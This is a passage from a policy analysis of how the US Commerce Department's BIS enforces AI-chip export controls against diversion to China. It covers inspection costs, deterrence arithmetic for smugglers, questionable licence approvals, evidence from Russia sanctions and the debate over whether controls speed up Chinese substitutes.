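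In the earlier example of 200 data centres, four of them empty, one round of inspections takes 105 visits. Suppose that the sites should hold a million chips in total and that BIS makes two such rounds a year, or 210 visits, with its own staff. If two officers go on each visit and each pair makes 70 visits a year, BIS needs six officers. The unit costs here are guesses, chosen to be fairly generous:

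| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Officers abroad | 6 at $500,000 each, including housing and security | $3.0 million |
| Travel | 210 visits at $3,000 each | $0.6 million |
| Registry and analysis | 15 staff at $250,000 each, plus $3 million for software | $6.8 million |
| Following up failures | 20 investigations at $200,000 each | $4.0 million |
| Total | | $14.4 million |

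At $35,000 each, including a share of the server, the million chips would be worth $35 billion. The programme would cost $14.40 per chip each year, or about 0.04% of the chips' value, and would take up about 6% of BIS's 2026 budget.

The result depends most on the number of sites. If the same million chips were in 2,000 smaller data centres and four were empty, each round would require 1,054 visits. BIS would need 62 officers, and the total cost would rise to about $48 million a year. That is still only 0.14% of the value of the chips, but 62 officers is more than five times the number BIS had abroad in 2024. BIS would probably find it harder to recruit and train that many people who understand data centres, and to persuade host governments to admit them, than to pay them.

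Taxpayers could cover either version from the funding increases that Congress is considering. Alternatively, owners could pay a fee when they register each chip. If chips stay in use for five years, the smaller programme would need a fee of $72 per chip, or 0.2% of the price. This would be fairer to small buyers than charging every site for its own audit. Congress would probably have to authorise the fee, because the 2018 Act forbids BIS to charge for processing licence applications.

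The government already collects far more than that on some chips. According to Morrison Foerster, H200s and similar chips bound for China are subject to a 25% tariff when they pass through the United States for testing. The tariff on a $30,000 chip is $7,500, so tariffs on fewer than 2,000 chips would fund the smaller programme for a year. But the money goes to the Treasury, and Congress would have to give it to BIS. The revenue is also unreliable while Beijing discourages Chinese companies from buying the chips.

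## How much can enforcement achieve against a determined state-backed buyer?

Even the larger inspection programme would cost little compared with the value of the chips it covered, but it might not achieve much. A buyer with a government behind it can outbid commercial customers, wait for years and set up a new front company whenever it loses one. No set of checks that BIS could run abroad would keep every chip from such a buyer. Enforcement can also aim, more modestly, to make diversion slower and more expensive and to discover it afterwards.

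Whether prevention is realistic depends on how many chips the buyer needs. A weapons laboratory might manage with 1,000 H100s, which fill 125 servers and cost roughly $35 million. A company that trains leading models needs tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. If the authorities stop one in ten shipments of 1,000 chips, the laboratory has a 90% chance of getting its whole order. The company needs 100 shipments to obtain 100,000 chips, so it can expect to lose about ten and has almost no chance of getting them all through. Officials stress military uses when they justify the controls, but those uses may need so few chips that they are the hardest to prevent.

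### When diversion pays

The smugglers who supply a state are often private businesses that want to make money, so a simple calculation helps to predict what they will do. Let g be a smuggler's gain if nobody catches the diversion, L the loss if somebody does, and p the probability of that happening. Diversion pays on average unless:

pL > (1 − p)g

To make smuggling unprofitable on average, the probability of being caught, p, must exceed g / (g + L), where g is the smuggler's gain if the deal succeeds and L is the loss if caught. If the smuggler stands to gain $10 million and lose $50 million, p must exceed 10/60, or 17%. If the smuggler works through a disposable front company and risks only $2 million, p must exceed 10/12, or 83%.

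The formula assumes that a smuggler who gets caught also loses the gain. Investigators often arrive after the buyer has paid and the front company's owners have moved the money. The smuggler then keeps g either way, and the condition for deterrence becomes pL > g, which is harder to meet:

| Loss if caught, for a gain of $10 million | Probability needed if the smuggler forfeits the gain | Probability needed if the smuggler keeps it |
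|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 83% | No probability is high enough |
| $20 million | 33% | 50% |
| $50 million | 17% | 20% |
| $200 million | 5% | 5% |

The last row is realistic for some companies. CNAS calculated that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. But p is the chance that a diversion is both detected and punished. If BIS detects half of all diversions and punishes a fifth of those it detects, p is 10%. CNAS notes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to any penalty. It also estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, more than twice BIS's annual enforcement budget of $55 million.

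Political interference can lower p further. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reports allegations by former officials that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. The New York Times reported that a Commerce investigation of a Singaporean company had stopped suddenly, according to Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026). According to the government's own history of the Megaspeed case, the Justice Department took the lead, which could be a more innocent reason for Commerce investigators to stop. A smuggler who heard either account would still have some reason to expect a slow response.

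A state can also raise g by paying more. The smallest gain that makes the job worthwhile to the smuggler is pL / (1 − p). If p is 50% and the smuggler risks $2 million, the buyer has to offer a profit of at least $2 million, which adds about 6% to the price of a $35 million order of 1,000 chips. If the smuggler risks $50 million, the required profit rises to $50 million and the price more than doubles. A rich state might pay that for 1,000 chips, but would find it much harder to do so for 100,000.

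### Penalties for companies with something to lose

Fines are unlikely to deter a front company with no assets, so it makes more sense to threaten penalties against the companies it depends on. It has to buy servers from a supplier, and if it poses as a cloud company, it usually has to rent space in a data centre. The supplier and the data centre operator may each have assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars and need a steady supply of new chips. If they face a real risk of losing that supply for ignoring warning signs, they have good reason to investigate a new customer before BIS does.

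A company with a great deal to lose can react before it is fined, as Nvidia did during a public scandal. In his prepared statement to the Senate, Huang said that Nvidia had created a vice president of global intelligence and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. It is harder to say whether the committee would turn away a large and profitable customer.

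BIS could also give front companies more to lose by requiring a deposit from buyers with no track record. If a company deposited $20 million for an order of 1,000 chips, its possible loss would rise from $2 million to $22 million, and the probability of being caught needed to deter it would fall from 83% to 31%. Honest start-ups would struggle to find that much cash, but a bank or insurer could guarantee the sum instead, and would then want to know who owned the company.

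Under the November 2026 rule, governments that host data centres also risk a lower export status if they tolerate evasion. That risk could persuade Malaysia to inspect more warehouses, but it does not deter China, which already has one of the worst statuses available.

### After the chips have gone

Once chips have reached China, BIS has almost no way to get them back. American agents cannot seize a server in Shanghai, and the Chinese government has no reason to do it for them. None of the best-known cases involves recovering a large number of chips from inside China, although agents have stopped some shipments on the way.

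Late discovery can still reduce the number of chips diverted. Suppose a front company plans to divert 10,000 chips in equal monthly shipments over a year. If BIS finds out after three months and the suppliers stop selling, about 7,500 chips are never diverted. If the company ships everything in three weeks, about as long as the alleged rush of shipments in the Supermicro case, discovery after three months stops none of them. The speed of detection therefore matters as much as its probability. Investigators can still learn from the diverted chips which distributors and shipping companies to watch.

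Random sampling could also inform policy, even if it stopped no shipments, by narrowing CNAS's estimated range for chip smuggling in 2024. The two ends of that range are so far apart that they call for very different responses.

### Routes that move

If BIS makes it harder to smuggle chips through Malaysia, smugglers can try a country where BIS has no officer and requires no licence for local buyers. Diverted chips reached Russia by many routes. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations asked four American chipmakers for data on their exports to Russia and ten other countries, including Finland, Turkey, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan.

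Enforcement can look more successful than it is when smugglers shift to other countries. Suppose smugglers send 100,000 chips a year through five countries, and better checks cut this to 40,000. Smuggling appears to have fallen by 60%, but if 30,000 of the remaining 60,000 chips now travel through other countries, it has fallen by only 30%. BIS would see the difference only if it also sampled chips in places it considered safe.

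When enforcement closes one smuggling route, opening another costs money. The smuggler has to find a new distributor and a plausible local company, and new partners may reveal the scheme. In a country with few large data centres, an order for 5,000 chips would also attract attention, so smaller markets can probably absorb some of the displaced trade, but not all of it.

The larger shift has been from buying chips to renting them. Tang and Tran describe cloud access as "a path of least resistance" around limits on physical exports. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, put China's use of foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is about seven times CNAS's median estimate of the chips smuggled in 2024. The two are not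 strictly comparable, because one measures computing power in use and the other counts chips that arrived in a single year. But if the rental figure is even roughly right, the remote-access rule could affect more computing power than all hardware inspections.

The 2027 forecast was made before the rule and is probably too high now. Some customers may return to smuggling if they lose their leases, so BIS should expect demand for diverted chips to rise around the February 2027 deadline.

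The buyer's own government can also refuse visits. The threat of listing works only on a company that still wants to buy American chips legally. If Beijing has already told its companies not to buy H200s, they would lose little if BIS withheld the chips.

### Licensed sales that go wrong

A state-backed buyer does not always need to smuggle chips, because it may be able to get a licence. In November 2026 several outlets reported that the Commerce Department had approved H200 chips for New Matrix, a Chinese company with an empty office. The story comes from a New York Times investigation by Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), cited here in its Turkish edition, *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*. The reporters visited the company's registered address, in a new industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing, and found a bare shell of a building with wires hanging where the lights should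 have been.

New Matrix was 17 months old, had left little trace online and was not listed in the building's directory. A Taiwanese summary, *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026), adds that property managers had no record of the company. Corporate filings connected its owners to a Chinese private equity fund that the US put on a trade blacklist in 2024. Two analysts thought New Matrix might be a cover for companies linked to the fund, but no government has confirmed this.

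Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* reports that the Times found the same problem at a second approved company. It quotes Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, who doubted that either Commerce or Nvidia was doing the checks needed to enforce the licence terms.

Swanson and colleagues say that New Matrix was approved to build H200s into servers, although some retellings describe it as a buyer of chips. The chips would then have gone to other companies, so BIS needed to know about both the assembler and its customers. An empty address does not prove that either was a front, and New Matrix might have registered at an unfinished building and worked elsewhere. The article does not show that any chips went missing, only that the review either missed or accepted an address that three journalists could discredit with one visit.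 A pre-licence check might have found the same thing, though BIS would have needed the Chinese commerce ministry to arrange it.

Companies applied for licenses to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS approved about a quarter of them, 879,868, between December 2025 and May 2026. Almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026). The committee also said that some of Nvidia's applications relied on possible smuggling fronts to handle the sales.

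AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, lists approvals of 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. The Pentagon has named all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told Reuters that this "calls into question" whether Commerce had seriously reviewed the applications. In Commerce's defence, the Pentagon added some of the approved companies to its list only after they got their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

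The Information reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, had pushed staff to approve H200 exports to China, sometimes over the objections of other agencies (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*). Commerce told Reuters that its licensing follows the January 2026 rule, which sets extra security conditions.

Few of these chips seem to have reached their buyers. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, reports that the entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped". Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "very few" shipments. Reuters has since reported that several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, and Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chip to China. By contrast, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026),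 citing the Times, reports that about 600,000 H200s are in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. That would be slightly more than all the Nvidia chips BIS had approved by the end of May, so the figure needs better confirmation.

If companies had used all these licences, the legal sales would have been about six times CNAS's median estimate of a year's smuggling, so even stopping all smuggling could not have offset them. So far, Beijing's reluctance appears to have held back H200 sales more than American enforcement has.

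### What happened with chips bound for Russia

Russia offers the best recent evidence on how a determined state gets around chip controls. The United States and its allies banned a wide range of electronics exports to Russia after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The controls failed to keep Western chips out of Russian missiles and drones, where they have continued to appear, and Senate staff concluded in 2024 that the controls had "consistently fallen short".

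At first sight, the volume of trade supports the same conclusion. The KSE Institute, a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023, only 10% less than before the invasion. These are the goods that Ukraine's allies consider most useful for making weapons, and they include many kinds of chips.

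But Russia was paying more for what it bought. The Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies found that the average price of export-controlled goods sold by China to Russia rose by 87% between 2021 and 2024. The price of similar goods sold to other countries rose by 9%. Import figures in dollars therefore hide part of the effect. If prices rise by 50% and spending falls by 10%, the buyer receives 0.9/1.5, or 60%, of the original quantity. (The 50% is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and years.)

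There is less evidence on delays. Conflict Armament Research, which traces the parts in captured weapons, examined a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at Kharkiv in January 2024. Most of its foreign electronics carried American brands. One component, made in March 2023, had travelled from a factory to North Korea, been built into the missile and reached Ukraine in less than ten months. The case shows that smugglers can be fairly quick, but not whether sanctions caused a delay, because nobody knows how long the trip would have taken without them.

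Leaky enforcement that barely slows a missile factory could still be a serious obstacle to an AI developer, whose chips cost far more and take up far more space. Many of the chips in a missile cost a few dollars each, so a manufacturer can pay twice the normal price with little effect on its budget, and a courier can carry enough for several missiles in a suitcase. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs about $3.5 billion at the normal price, fills 12,500 servers and needs a dedicated power supply. A price rise of 87% would add roughly $3 billion.

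### The case that leaky controls still matter

Supporters of the controls can concede that smuggling will continue and still argue that total computing power decides the outcome. More chips let a developer train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. A country with a tenth of its rival's computing power can do all three, but on a much smaller scale.

The licence applications give a rough idea of what China would buy if it could. In about six months, sellers applied to ship roughly 24 times as many chips there as CNAS's median estimate of the number smuggled in all of 2024. Some applications may overlap or be inflated, and demand has grown since 2024, but a large gap would remain even after big corrections to either number. On this view, the controls have worked fairly well, because they should be judged against open trade rather than a perfect embargo.

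China's own chip production doesn't come close to filling the gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Epoch AI's comparison of the two leading chip designers, Somala and Bye (2026) multiplied the number of chips by their performance and found that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei plans stronger chips and larger linked systems, but Somala and Bye expect export controls to keep it from catching up by 2030.

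In a second Epoch AI study, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite pictures to estimate that Huawei's flagship AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. They expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. One data centre may not represent the whole country, but this one is among China's biggest.

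After a classified briefing in April 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees both concluded that the controls had strengthened America's advantage, even though China was using smuggling and remote access to get around them (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). Both men favour tighter controls, and outsiders can't check the intelligence.

This argument supports having controls more strongly than it supports spending more to enforce them. CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training capacity China added in 2024. If that is right, stopping half of all smuggling would have cut the added capacity by about 5%. At the top of CNAS's range (40%), it would have cut it by 20%. The benefit might grow if Washington closes the legal routes and smuggled chips become a larger share of the total. Without any enforcement, smuggling would presumably expand towards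 the level of demand, so the current figures understate how much smuggling existing enforcement prevents.

### The case that controls speed up Chinese substitutes

Critics reply that the controls give China's chipmakers a protected market. A Chinese developer that can't rely on Nvidia has to buy from Huawei or one of its competitors. The money pays for better designs, and each new customer helps find and fix faults in the software. In time, China would have a chip industry that American rules couldn't restrict. The Washington think tank Brookings published a version of this argument in 2026, warning policymakers not to risk America's market lead in a "misguided effort" to hold China back.

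Sales figures support the critics. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market was around 95% in 2022, according to Mills. By July 2026 Chinese chips had passed half of the home market, as Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported. Figures from the research firm IDC cover the first half of 2026, by way of AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026):

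| AI chips shipped in China, January–June 2026 | Number | Share | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% | Down 44% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% | Up 86% |
| All suppliers | 2,008,000 | 100% | |

Analysts expect Chinese chips to eventually supply 90% of China's domestic market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, plans to install 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia, and that planned national investment in computing totals $532 billion over five years.

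These numbers count chips, but they are a poor measure of how much computing the chips can do. Huawei shipped nearly as many chips in China as Nvidia did, yet according to the title of Li's article, Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the original controls for underestimating this approach, which it calls inefficient but effective. However, the approach requires a great many chips, and Huawei can't yet make enough.

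Production limits are the main weakness in the critics' case, at least for the next few years. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, found that Chinese AI chips were not yet plentiful or powerful enough to meet local demand. If Huawei already sells everything it can make, a crackdown on smuggling can't quickly increase its output, though it can raise Huawei's prices and profits and encourage investment in new factories. Those factories need advanced equipment that separate export controls restrict. Chip controls are therefore much less likely to backfire while the equipment controls hold, but the critics' argument becomes far stronger if Chinese companies learn to make the equipment themselves.

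It is also unclear how much of the shift American policy has caused. China was subsidising its chip industry long before October 2022. When the US offered to sell H200s in 2026, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. A government that turns down chips to protect its own manufacturers would probably have supported those manufacturers without controls. But the controls may have persuaded Beijing that it could not trust American suppliers, in which case lifting the controls now would not bring back the old market.

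Every smuggled Nvidia chip gives a Chinese developer more computing power today, but it also keeps that developer on Nvidia's software and takes a possible sale away from Huawei. Someone who cares mostly about the next two years should want BIS to stop these chips, but the smuggling might matter less to a person who is focused on the 2030s and thinks a lack of demand is holding Huawei back.

The right time horizon depends partly on how fast AI develops. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) puts recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, at the centre of the debate over technology controls. If this process speeds up research a great deal, a country that is a year ahead could extend its lead before its rival has built enough factories, so even a short delay would be valuable. If progress is more gradual, China has time to build its own supply,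 and a year's delay matters much less. Rhodium compares strict enforcement with bargaining over chips, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either.
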